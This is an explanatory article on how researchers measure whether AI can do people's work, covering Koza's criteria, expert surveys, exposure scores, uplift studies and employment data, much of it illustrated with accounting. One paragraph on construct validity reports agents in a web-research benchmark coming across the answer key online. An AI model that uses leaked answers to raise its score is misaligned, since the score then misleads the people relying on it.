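# Measuring whether AI competes with people at work: exposure scores, expert comparisons, task length and uplift trials

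## What a claim of human-competitive work must specify

An AI system is human-competitive at a kind of work if it can do that work at least as well as a stated group of people, at a stated reliability and cost. Labour economists try to measure this to learn which jobs AI will change. AI companies and government safety institutes try to measure it to learn whether a new model might let an amateur do dangerous laboratory work, or let a company improve its own AI faster. Most published evidence about AI systems does not answer these questions directly, because it consists of benchmark scores, which record how a system did on a fixed set of test tasks under a scoring rule.

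DualEntry, which sells accounting software, ran 19 general-purpose models through 101 accounting workflows, including bank reconciliation and the month-end close. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a headline accuracy of 77.3%. A finance director cannot decide from that figure alone whether to hand the monthly financial report to a model. The director would also need to know how a junior accountant would do on the same workflows, whether the errors fall on stationery expenses or on the cash balance, and how long a person would need to find them.

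### Earlier definitions

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, wanted a stricter standard than success on a test. Genetic programming varies and recombines a population of computer programs and keeps those that perform best. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) listed eight criteria and called a result human-competitive if it met any one of them. For instance, a result qualifies if it matches a past patented invention, if a journal would publish it as new science regardless of its origin, or if it "holds its own or wins" in a regulated competition with human contestants. According to Genetic Programming Inc., in *Definition of "Human-Competitive"*, the aim was for results to earn the label without any allowance for having come from a machine, and for the field to move past toy problems.

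Koza counted 76 human-competitive results, including the rediscovery of an electrical filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917 and a soccer-playing program that finished mid-table among 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup. The Humies, annual prizes for such results, used Koza's eight criteria until 2026, then cut them to four. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* lists both sets. Under the new criteria, a competitor must win and an invention must be new enough to patent today, so the filter and the soccer program would no longer qualify on the grounds they once did.

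Koza's criteria apply to a single result, regardless of how many runs failed or how much the computing cost. They suit invention, where one good filter design makes up for a thousand bad ones, but are poorly suited to a monthly report, which a firm needs to be correct every month.

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, sets a standard for whole economies, defining artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" rules out a system that succeeds only with a person's help. But the definition leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. It also sets no condition on cost. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published in 2026 put less weight on AGI and more on present-day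 concerns.

Surveys of AI researchers had to be more exact because respondents were predicting when machines would reach a given level of ability. In a questionnaire reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey with a stricter standard, under which unaided machines must do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

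The organisation AI Impacts has kept that wording in later rounds, and the answers depend heavily on the remaining words. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report predictions that 2,778 researchers made in October 2023. The respondents gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2047. For every *occupation*, under the same condition, the date was 2116. The predictions are three years old, and the gap of about seventy years between the dates now matters more than the dates themselves. The gap is odd because an occupation would seem to be made of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but different people answered the two questions, and those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers and surgeons individually. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that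 some respondents may also have pictured only physical work when they read "occupation", or assumed that employers must actually adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

### Six choices

To produce the monthly report, someone gathers bank and sales records, assigns each transaction to a category, reconciles the ledger with the bank, investigates any differences and writes up the results for the managers. A claim that AI can do this must specify the tasks, the people AI is compared with, the standard of quality, the reliability, the cost and time, and the amount of human help. Changing any one of these can make a true claim false.

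A claim of human-competitive work must specify whether the task is the calculations alone or everything from logging in to delivering the output. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested AI agents, meaning models that operate software tools by themselves, on a financial assistant's routine tasks. The agents had less trouble with the mathematics than with finding the right files, following naming rules and delivering the output to the right place, and many failed at authentication. Agents have improved since, but a system can still pass on "work out the figures" and fail on "produce the report from the company's own systems".

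A claim must specify which people the AI is compared with. "A typical human" is a very low standard for bookkeeping, because most people have never closed a set of books. The same AI draft might be better than the work of a shop owner who does the accounts in their spare time, but worse than that of a finance team with a controller who reviews everything. The human comparison can vary even within one survey. Grace and colleagues compared AI with a fluent amateur in translation and with a professional game tester in Atari games.

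Measured quality depends on who grades the work and what they check. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had 20 agents build financial spreadsheets and traced the causes of wrong final figures. One agent paid the full monthly salary twice a month. Another used simple interest where the client had asked for the Canadian compound method. A grader who looked only at layout and clarity could pass both workbooks. Among the 12 strongest agents, misread instructions and poor professional judgment explained 85% of the faulty attempts, while errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet explained only 13%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors than the weaker ones, but no fewer errors of reading or judgment. As models improve, their mistakes may therefore become harder to spot, which makes the choice of grader more important.

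A system with a respectable accuracy score can still be unreliable over a whole job. An article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 records still leaves ten wrong. If errors occur independently, the chance of an error-free ledger is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. To produce an error-free ledger nine months in ten, a system could make only one error in roughly 95,000 records. Few human bookkeepers would meet that standard either, and firms rely on checks to catch mistakes. Checks on totals catch some, but they miss an expense in the wrong category because the totals still agree. *Staying on Task* (2026) notes that when an agent reconciles 20,000 invoice lines and the final ledger is wrong, whoever has to fix it cannot learn from a single pass-or-fail score whether the agent dropped one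 invoice or made a slip that shifted every later entry onto the wrong record.

The time budget can reverse the ranking of agents and humans. RE-Bench, an older benchmark of AI research engineering, compared agents with human experts at several time budgets. The agents scored four times as high as the humans at two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents at 32 total hours, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The exact crossing point applies only to the models of that time, but a report of either budget alone would have shown a clear winner. Spending can also change the result, since a developer can often buy a better one by letting an agent run longer. In the wealth-management tests, however, agents that "try harder" could run up costs without a matching gain in accuracy.

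Human help is the easiest of the six to overlook, because much of it happens before the work starts. In the same tests, each task came in two versions, one with only a goal and one with clearer steps and formats. The clearer brief generally raised accuracy at little or no extra cost. But somebody has to write it, and in a real finance department, knowing what to ask for is a good part of the job.

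A complete claim about the monthly report, specific enough to be tested and shown false, might read as follows (the numbers are invented): "Given a one-page instruction and the bank and sales records of a retail firm with fewer than fifty staff, the system produces the report within a day, for under $200 and with no further human input. An experienced accountant accepts the report without correction in 95 months out of 100."

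### Replacing a worker and helping one

Two studies of AI in accounting reached opposite conclusions, largely because accountants worked with the AI in only one of them. Penrose, a New York company, built AccountingBench to test whether leading models could close a real business's books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* presents the 2025 results as evidence that such models were unfit for accurate accounting. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT used task records from 79 small and mid-sized firms to study accountants who worked with AI software. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that those with AI finished their monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those without it and kept more detailed records. The accountants using AI closed their books in about two weeks, according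 to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

Those 7.5 days are an estimate of uplift, the difference AI access makes to what people achieve, compared with similar people without it. But the two groups may not have been similar, because firms chose whether to use the software, and a firm that adopts new tools early may have closed its books faster anyway. Only a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to AI access by chance, can rule that out. Junior staff also gained less than senior accountants. They tended to accept the software's suggestions, while senior accountants stepped in when it signalled low confidence.

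An AI that is too unreliable to replace a worker can still save money as a helper. Suppose the report takes an accountant ten hours at $50 an hour, or $500. An AI draft costs $5, takes two hours to check and is good enough 40% of the time. When it isn't, the accountant starts again. The average cost is $5 for the draft, $100 for the check and $300 for redoing the report 60% of the time. That comes to $405, a saving of 19%. If the check takes eight hours, the average rises to $705, which is more than the cost of not using the AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates savings in this way, by assuming that people try the AI first and fix the work if needed. The calculation here assumes that the accountant catches every bad draft, which the behaviour of the junior staff gives us reason to doubt.

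Some forecasters define replacement by what an employer would choose, which combines quality, cost and reliability in one decision. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the term Automated Coder for an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar test for research, in which the alternative to AI is the best human researchers in the world. These definitions compare AI alone with people alone. An AI could pass the coding test while the company keeps all its engineers, because the two together may work better than either alone. No one can observe the choice directly, because no company faces it, and the forecasters say it is unclear which measured ability would correspond to it.

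### What the assessor wants to know

How to make the six choices depends on the outcome being studied. For lost or changed jobs, the comparison is with an ordinary worker at the ordinary wage, and the AI must be reliable enough for an employer to accept. Both replacement and uplift matter. If AI lets each accountant serve more clients, a firm may take on more clients or employ fewer accountants, and testing the AI can't show which it will do.

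Testing whether AI gives people dangerous abilities they previously lacked requires a different comparison, between an untrained person with AI and a similar person with only the internet and books. The standard of reliability is also lower, because someone who wants to cause harm may need to succeed only once. A method that works one time in twenty is useless for producing a monthly report, but over fifty independent attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the person can tolerate the failures and recognise the success. Koza's practice of counting only the best result is therefore about right here, although it is unhelpful for assessing work such as bookkeeping.

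A claim that AI speeds up AI development is about the pace of a whole research organisation. An AI that writes code ten times faster will not make research ten times faster if experiments still have to wait for the same computer chips. METR (2025), a group that evaluates the abilities of advanced AI, noted that experts disagree significantly about what existing measurements imply. Some expect automated AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt it. To find where they disagree, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction.

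### From tasks to occupations, and from tests to the world

Most studies of jobs start by dividing occupations into tasks. The standard source is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their relevance, importance and frequency. This approach makes work countable, and it suits accounting fairly well. The firms in the Choi and Xie study used AI mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for audit, tax strategy or valuation, so "accountant" is too coarse a unit. But a list of tasks omits much of what Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Tasks in real workplaces connect to other tasks and other people, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Perhaps this is why the survey respondents put the automation of all occupations seventy years after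 the automation of all tasks.

Construct validity, a term from the theory of testing, is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) examined the logs of agents taking a web-research benchmark and found that some had come across the benchmark's dataset, including the answers, on a public site. One of them carried on without using the answer. If an agent does use the answer, its score measures the ability to find an answer key. An accounting test built on a company's published accounts would run the same risk.

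Predictive validity is whether a measure predicts later outcomes outside the test, and a sound measure can lack it. A test might measure report-writing perfectly and still not predict what happens to bookkeepers' jobs, if clients insist on having a person who is accountable for the numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a small example of the gap between benchmarks and outside outcomes. Forecasters who had registered predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, but they underestimated AI revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

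Researchers have developed four main kinds of measure. Exposure scores rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or how much of it people already use AI for. In expert comparisons, of which GDPval is the best known, graders choose between an AI's finished work and a professional's without knowing which is which. A time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a statistical model predicts that an AI will succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Uplift trials randomly assign people or tasks to AI access or a comparison condition and measure the difference in outcomes. Newer studies, some of which draw on these four methods, try to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research.

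## How exposure scores rate occupations

To build an exposure score, most researchers take an occupation's task list from O*NET, rate each task and add up the weighted ratings. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2017), the best-known early attempt, rated whole occupations instead. It estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They picked nine O*NET ratings of things they expected machines to find hard, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They trained a statistical classifier to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings, then used it to estimate the probability that each occupation would be labelled 1. Occupations above 0.7 employed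 47% of US workers, and Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do this work within "perhaps a decade or two".

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and found that it reproduced most of their labels for the other half. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong. Frey and Osborne expected highly creative work to stay out of reach for decades, so the classifier gave jobs that require originality a lower risk of automation. Writers come near the top of several newer exposure rankings. A yes-or-no label for a whole occupation also can't describe a job in which computers take over only half the tasks.

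### From tasks to a score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated individual tasks. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time that a worker of average expertise needs for a task, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task gets one of these labels:

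- **E0, no exposure:** the LLM does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure through software:** a chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but software built on the LLM could.

Raters also used the label E3 for tasks that need a system able to read or create images, and the researchers counted E3 as E2 in their analysis. The researchers called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Raters could apply it easily, and the researchers set it fairly high because they guessed real savings would be smaller than the estimates.

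They then calculated three scores for each occupation. Writing E1 and E2 for the weighted shares of tasks with those labels, the scores are:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

The half in β allows for the extra investment that software requires, but it is a convention, not an estimate of how much of the software firms will build. The main occupation scores give tasks that O*NET lists as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones.

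An invented occupation, accounts assistant in a small shop, has three core tasks and two supplemental ones. Core tasks get double weight, so the weights add up to eight units. Each core task therefore counts for 0.25 of the total and each supplemental task for 0.125.

| Task | Weight | Label | Adds to β | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter paper receipts in the ledger | 0.25 | E3, counted as E2 | 0.125 | 30% |
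| Reconcile the ledger with the bank | 0.25 | E2 | 0.125 | 20% |
| Count the cash in the tills | 0.25 | E0 | 0 | 30% |
| Write payment reminders | 0.125 | E1 | 0.125 | 10% |
| Summarise new tax guidance | 0.125 | E1 | 0.125 | 10% |

The occupation's α is 0.25, its β is 0.5 and its ζ is 0.75. β does not account for how much working time each task takes, so a β of 0.5 does not mean that AI can do half the job or save half the time. With a chatbot alone, the assistant halves the time for the last two tasks, which saves 10% of the working week. If someone builds the software for receipts and reconciliation and the shop buys it, the saving rises to 35%. Another job with the same β could have much larger or smaller savings.

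Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% depends heavily on the weight given to E2, the rating for tasks that need additional software. Based on human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed was 3% with no weight on E2 and 49% with full weight. The bar for E2 was also low, since a rater only had to find the software "easy to imagine". One worked example in the instructions rates negotiating purchases or contracts as E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its point of view and let an LLM settle the dispute.

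### Scores built from actual use

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and Claude's usage data show enough work-related use of it. Automated use, where Claude does the task, gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

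Suppose firms' software sends receipts to Claude for automatic processing, and people ask Claude for help with payment reminders and tax summaries, but reconciliation appears too rarely in the data to count. The accounts assistant's observed exposure is then 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40.

The gap between what seems feasible with AI and what people use it for is much wider in real occupations. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94% and the observed score was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero.

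The 2023 ratings match Anthropic's raw usage data fairly well. Only about 15% of O*NET tasks were labelled E1, but they accounted for 68% of Claude use. Roughly half were labelled E0, and these accounted for 3%. The finished score can't be used to test the ratings again, because it leaves out anything the 2023 raters thought infeasible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes this point about a similar hybrid score, which is partly theoretical and so isn't independent evidence of AI adoption.

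In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, rather than using the 2023 ratings. They used an AI model to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which many occupations share. They classified the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If someone asks how to mend a leaking tap, the user's goal is a repair and the AI's action is teaching.

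An occupation's applicability score is the sum of the scores for its work activities, leaving out any activity that makes up less than 0.05% of Copilot use. Each activity's score is the product of three numbers: how important the activity is to the occupation, how often Copilot completed the user's task, and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity has an importance weight of 0.2, and Copilot completes the task 80% of the time and can handle at least a moderate part of the activity in half of the conversations, the activity adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. The researchers calculate the sum once for user goals and once for AI actions, then average the two to get the final score.

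Media and communication workers scored 0.38 and forest and conservation workers 0.03, roughly as expected. But baggage porters, bellhops and concierges scored 0.30, just above computer occupations at 0.29. This is probably because people ask a free chatbot for the kind of information a concierge gives, and that activity counts toward the score of every occupation that shares it. The conversations don't show whether any concierge used Copilot at work.

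Usage scores also depend on whose usage the researchers can see. Tomlinson and colleagues note that Claude's users do a lot of coding, while ChatGPT's do more writing. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that such scores mix what AI is useful for with the occupations of a platform's users. Even consumer and business data from the same company gave employment estimates with opposite signs.

### The US government's categories

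In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The categories combine five sources. Two are the usage scores from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the other three are theoretical. Of the theoretical sources, the first is by Eloundou and colleagues, the second applies their framework with GPT-3.5 as the rater, and the third, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, uses survey respondents' judgments of which human abilities relate to ten AI applications.

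For each source, BLS converts an occupation's score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then takes the median rank across the theoretical sources and the median across the usage sources, and a clustering algorithm uses these two medians to sort occupations into the four groups. Three of the five sources depend on the work of Eloundou and colleagues. One is their own ratings, the GPT-3.5 ratings reuse their framework, and Anthropic uses their ratings as a filter.

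BLS says explicitly that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate the chance that employers will adopt AI or replace workers with it. A low category does not mean a job is safe. The categories are also purely relative because they are based on percentile ranks. If better AI doubled every occupation's score, no occupation would move up a category.

BLS staff have used exposure estimates to decide which tasks and occupations to research more closely. That is a modest use, and it suits the evidence. Older kinds of automation can also shrink an occupation. TechInformed reports that BLS expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28% by 2035, and that BLS points to automated phone systems as a reason.

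### Who does the rating

Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings from people and from GPT-4. The two agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so labeling at random at that rate would have produced about 75% agreement. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22. It was higher for β, at 0.59, and the two agreed better still on whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

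Human and model raters both have weaknesses. The human raters knew language models well, but most did not do the jobs they were rating. They often rated general activities without knowing which occupation each belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails a receipt. A model can rate every task in the context of its occupation at little cost, but its answers change with the wording of the prompt.

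Exposure scores also change with the choice of model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico gave three newer models the same instructions and tasks. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. In *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues note that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that combine mental and physical work, while ratings were stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work.

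Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, got more encouraging results from two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their prompt described the AI's abilities in detail, which left less for each model to assume. Claude gave higher scores on average, but the two models ranked occupations in much the same order, so rankings may be safer to use than the scores themselves. However, two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

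### How far different scores agree

Scores built by different methods often rank occupations differently. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank and colleagues, 2023) compared scores in pairs and found that, on average, one explained only 11% of the variation in the other. The highest figure was 49%, for two scores from the same study. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also found that scores "do not rank jobs similarly", though the newer ones agreed slightly better. Microsoft's applicability scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, so one explains about half of the variation in the other.

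The scores differ on which workers appear to be at risk. The International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) reports correlations between exposure and wages that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) calculated for their review *AI and jobs*. Frey and Osborne's probabilities tend to be higher for low-paid occupations (a correlation of −0.56), while the scores of Eloundou and colleagues tend to be higher for well-paid ones (+0.42). Microsoft's score has almost no relationship with wages (0.13), though Tomlinson and colleagues weighted occupations by employment, which may explain part of the difference.

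Some of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Frey and Osborne asked about full automation by any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while Eloundou and colleagues asked about saving time with a language model. A warehouse worker can therefore rank high on one and low on the other without contradiction. But the results are hard to combine for occupations such as paralegals. Frey and Osborne put paralegals in the high-risk group, while Microsoft's score for legal support workers, the group that includes them, is 0.06, the same as for construction helpers. Two careers advisers who each consulted a different one of these sources would give a paralegal opposite advice.

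### Old task lists and old models

All of these scores describe jobs as they were when someone wrote down the tasks or abilities. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly O*NET updates since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks, but these updates come after the work has changed. New technology also often leads firms to reorganise a job rather than remove tasks from it. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Banks opened more branches, and tellers spent more time on relationships with customers. A task list from before the machines would have included the task they took over, but not the work that replaced it.

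Lists also treat tasks as independent. Suppose the accounts assistant notices a missing payment while counting the cash, and it explains a difference in the ledger. Automating the reconciliation alone may lose that explanation. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if task lists did not validly represent most work.

Ratings also go out of date as AI improves. Under the 2023 instructions, raters had to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Today's agents can search the web and operate software. If an agent could open the shop's ledger and read its scanned receipts, two of the accounts assistant's tasks would change from software-dependent to directly exposed, and β would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 with no change in the job.

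Dominski and Lee tried to make the score reflect advances in AI. They had models estimate how much of each task AI could do at five stages of development, from machine learning before ChatGPT to autonomous agents. In GPT-4o's ratings, mean exposure rose from 25 out of 100 at the first stage to 81 at the last. These ratings are a model's estimates based on descriptions of AI's abilities, and some look far too high. At the agent stage, every occupation scored at least 43, including dishwashers, for whom Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks.

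*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) re-rated O*NET tasks for 2026 systems by giving the rating models evidence about what AI systems can do, instead of relying on the models' impressions. Some tasks moved from E2 to E1 because agents no longer needed special software. Many more tasks were rated E0 than in 2023 because the method is more cautious when evidence is missing. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found a similar pattern with seven rating models, which put 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41% in the 2023 ratings. Differences between old and new scores therefore reflect both progress in AI and a change in how strict the raters are, so a lower score does not mean that AI has become weaker.

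### Price, reliability and demand

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* describes exposure scores as "conjecture" rather than measurements. That description is a little harsh for usage scores, which do measure AI use, but even they omit much of what an employer would want to know.

None of the scores includes a price. Suppose the accounts assistant earns $25 an hour and spends 12 hours a week on receipts. Software that halves the time saves $150 a week, so the shop gains if the software costs $50 a week and loses if it costs $300. The label is the same at either price, and would be the same in a country where the assistant earned $3 an hour and even the $50 software cost more than it saved. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that they also left out wages and the cost of equipment.

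Raters consider reliability only when judging "equal quality", and they do so from a one-line task description without running any system. A tool that misreads one receipt in ten and a tool that misreads one in ten thousand could get the same label if the rater imagined good output. Microsoft's score includes a completion rate, but an AI model estimates it from the conversation alone, so the estimate can't account for mistakes the user finds later. In a separate check of the method, human judges agreed only weakly with one another about whether the chatbot had completed the task.

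Exposure ratings also don't show whether anyone would pay for the AI's work. The 2023 ratings classify authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Anthropic thinks an LLM could speed up this task, but has not seen Claude do it. More generally, it lists legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to check the output as possible obstacles to using AI for a task. Usage data measure demand better than ratings do, but someone who asks a free chatbot to draft a contract might not be willing to pay for the draft or sign it.

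## What exposure scores have predicted about jobs

AI eliminates a job with a high exposure score only if several other conditions hold. The AI has to cost less than the worker, and the employer has to buy it and reorganise the work around it. The tasks that AI can't do must not hold up the rest. And customers must not respond to lower prices by buying so much more that the employer still needs the worker.

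### From an exposed task to a changed job

In *Beyond AI exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) examined which tasks are cost-effective to automate with computer vision. A firm gains only if the wages it saves exceed the cost of building and running the system, and much of the building cost is the same for one worker as for a thousand. Suppose software that reads receipts costs $100,000 to build and saves a shop $7,800 a year of an accounts assistant's time. A single shop would need almost 13 years to recover the money, while a chain of fifty would need about three months.

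The building cost also varies between tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the complexity of more than 420 visual O*NET tasks by counting how many separate classifications each task requires and how many categories each classification has. One task needs 20 classifications, while identifying an animal needs only one, but with 500 possible species. The first estimates are rough because they came from a ChatGPT model. The paper's main question is when a firm does better to automate part of a task than all of it. If automating faded and handwritten receipts would cost more than the wages it saved, a shop might pay for software that reads only the clear ones, leaving its assistant with a smaller job.

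Employers also have to act on what AI can do. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which employers saw evidence of AI's abilities. The employers had underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate, and they raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans to match. Instead, they expected higher productivity, new roles and more training. An employer who expects to keep everyone may still cut jobs in a recession.

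The tasks that AI leaves to a worker can protect the job, or even make it more valuable. In an "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one bad step spoils the whole product. Suppose a job has four steps and the worker gets each one right 90% of the time, so 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the output is good. If AI takes over three steps and does them perfectly, 90% of the output is good. Training the worker to get the remaining step right 99% of the time would have added 6.6 percentage points of good output before the AI arrived. It now adds 9, so the employer has more reason than before to keep a careful worker.

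Gans and Goldfarb, whose work Anthropic cites, argue that if most jobs follow this model, employment may not respond until AI has reached every task. An average exposure score would then be the wrong summary, because a job with 90% of its tasks exposed could be as safe as one with 40%. The kind of task also matters for pay. Autor and Thompson, whose work Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) discuss in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, argue that an occupation may employ fewer people at higher wages when technology takes over the tasks that need little expertise, and that wages may fall when it takes over the expert tasks.

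Demand can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 30%, and the price falls in the same proportion. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to a price by the elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant, sales are proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, so they change by a factor of 0.7^(−ε). Employment is labour per unit times units sold:

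new employment ÷ old employment = 0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1−ε)

Employment falls to 84% of its old level if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises to 143% if ε is 2. The same technology can therefore reduce employment in one occupation and increase it in another with the same exposure score.

The assumption about the price is generous. If wages make up only half of the firm's costs, using 30% less labour per unit lowers the price by 15% at most. With ε at 2, sales then rise by 38% and employment ends at 97% of its old level. To keep employment steady, ε would have to be about 2.2. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, the price and sales don't change, and employment falls to 70% of its old level.

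### Frey and Osborne's forecasts, a decade later

Frey and Osborne's probabilities first appeared in 2013. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares them with the change in US employment between 2019 and 2024 in 70 occupations. High-risk occupations, those with a probability of at least 0.7, lost 3% of their jobs on average. Moderate-risk occupations lost 6%, and low-risk occupations, those below 0.3, gained 8%.

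The low-risk group did best on average, as Frey and Osborne would have expected, but the pattern was much weaker for individual occupations. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations and in 8 of the 16 low-risk ones. A prediction that every high-risk occupation would shrink and every low-risk one would grow would have been right for 29 of the 52. The averages give each occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. Fashion and other models had a 98% probability of computerisation, but their employment rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate group.

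Some of the forecasts look accurate. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, whose probability of computerisation was 0.99, and by 47% among switchboard operators, at 0.96. But it also fell by 42% among roofers' helpers, who were in the high-risk group too, and computers are an unlikely cause of that decline. The period includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues do not claim to separate its effects from those of technology. Their 70 occupations are also an odd sample of Frey and Osborne's 702, because they all come from Microsoft's lists of the occupations with the highest and lowest AI applicability.

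Microsoft's score was a worse guide to job losses. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations with the highest applicability and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. The test is somewhat unfair because employers had no generative AI to use for most of those years. Employment in the high-applicability group did fall slightly in 2024, the last year of the data.

Headcounts can also hide disruption. If a firm dismisses ten clerks and hires ten who work better with the new software, employment in the occupation doesn't change. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* therefore used unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020 to estimate workers' likelihood of receiving benefits by occupation, state and month. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1% of the variation, the best single score explained 11%, and all the scores combined explained 29%. Adding the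 scores to a model that already included education, skills, state and time of year raised the explained share from 58% to 76%. Lund and colleagues report nearly identical figures from a later version of the study.

The study's title therefore holds for the scores combined, but hardly for any single score. Even the combined result is weaker evidence than it looks that the scores can predict future unemployment. The researchers fitted the weight on each score to the unemployment records, then tested the model on held-out portions of the same decade, not on later years. A dozen or so scores can also reflect other differences between occupations, such as how seasonal the work is, so technology may not account for all of the extra 18 points.

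### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence from the years since ChatGPT's release comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records came from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by β, the exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues that gives half weight to tasks needing extra software.

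The researchers found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%.

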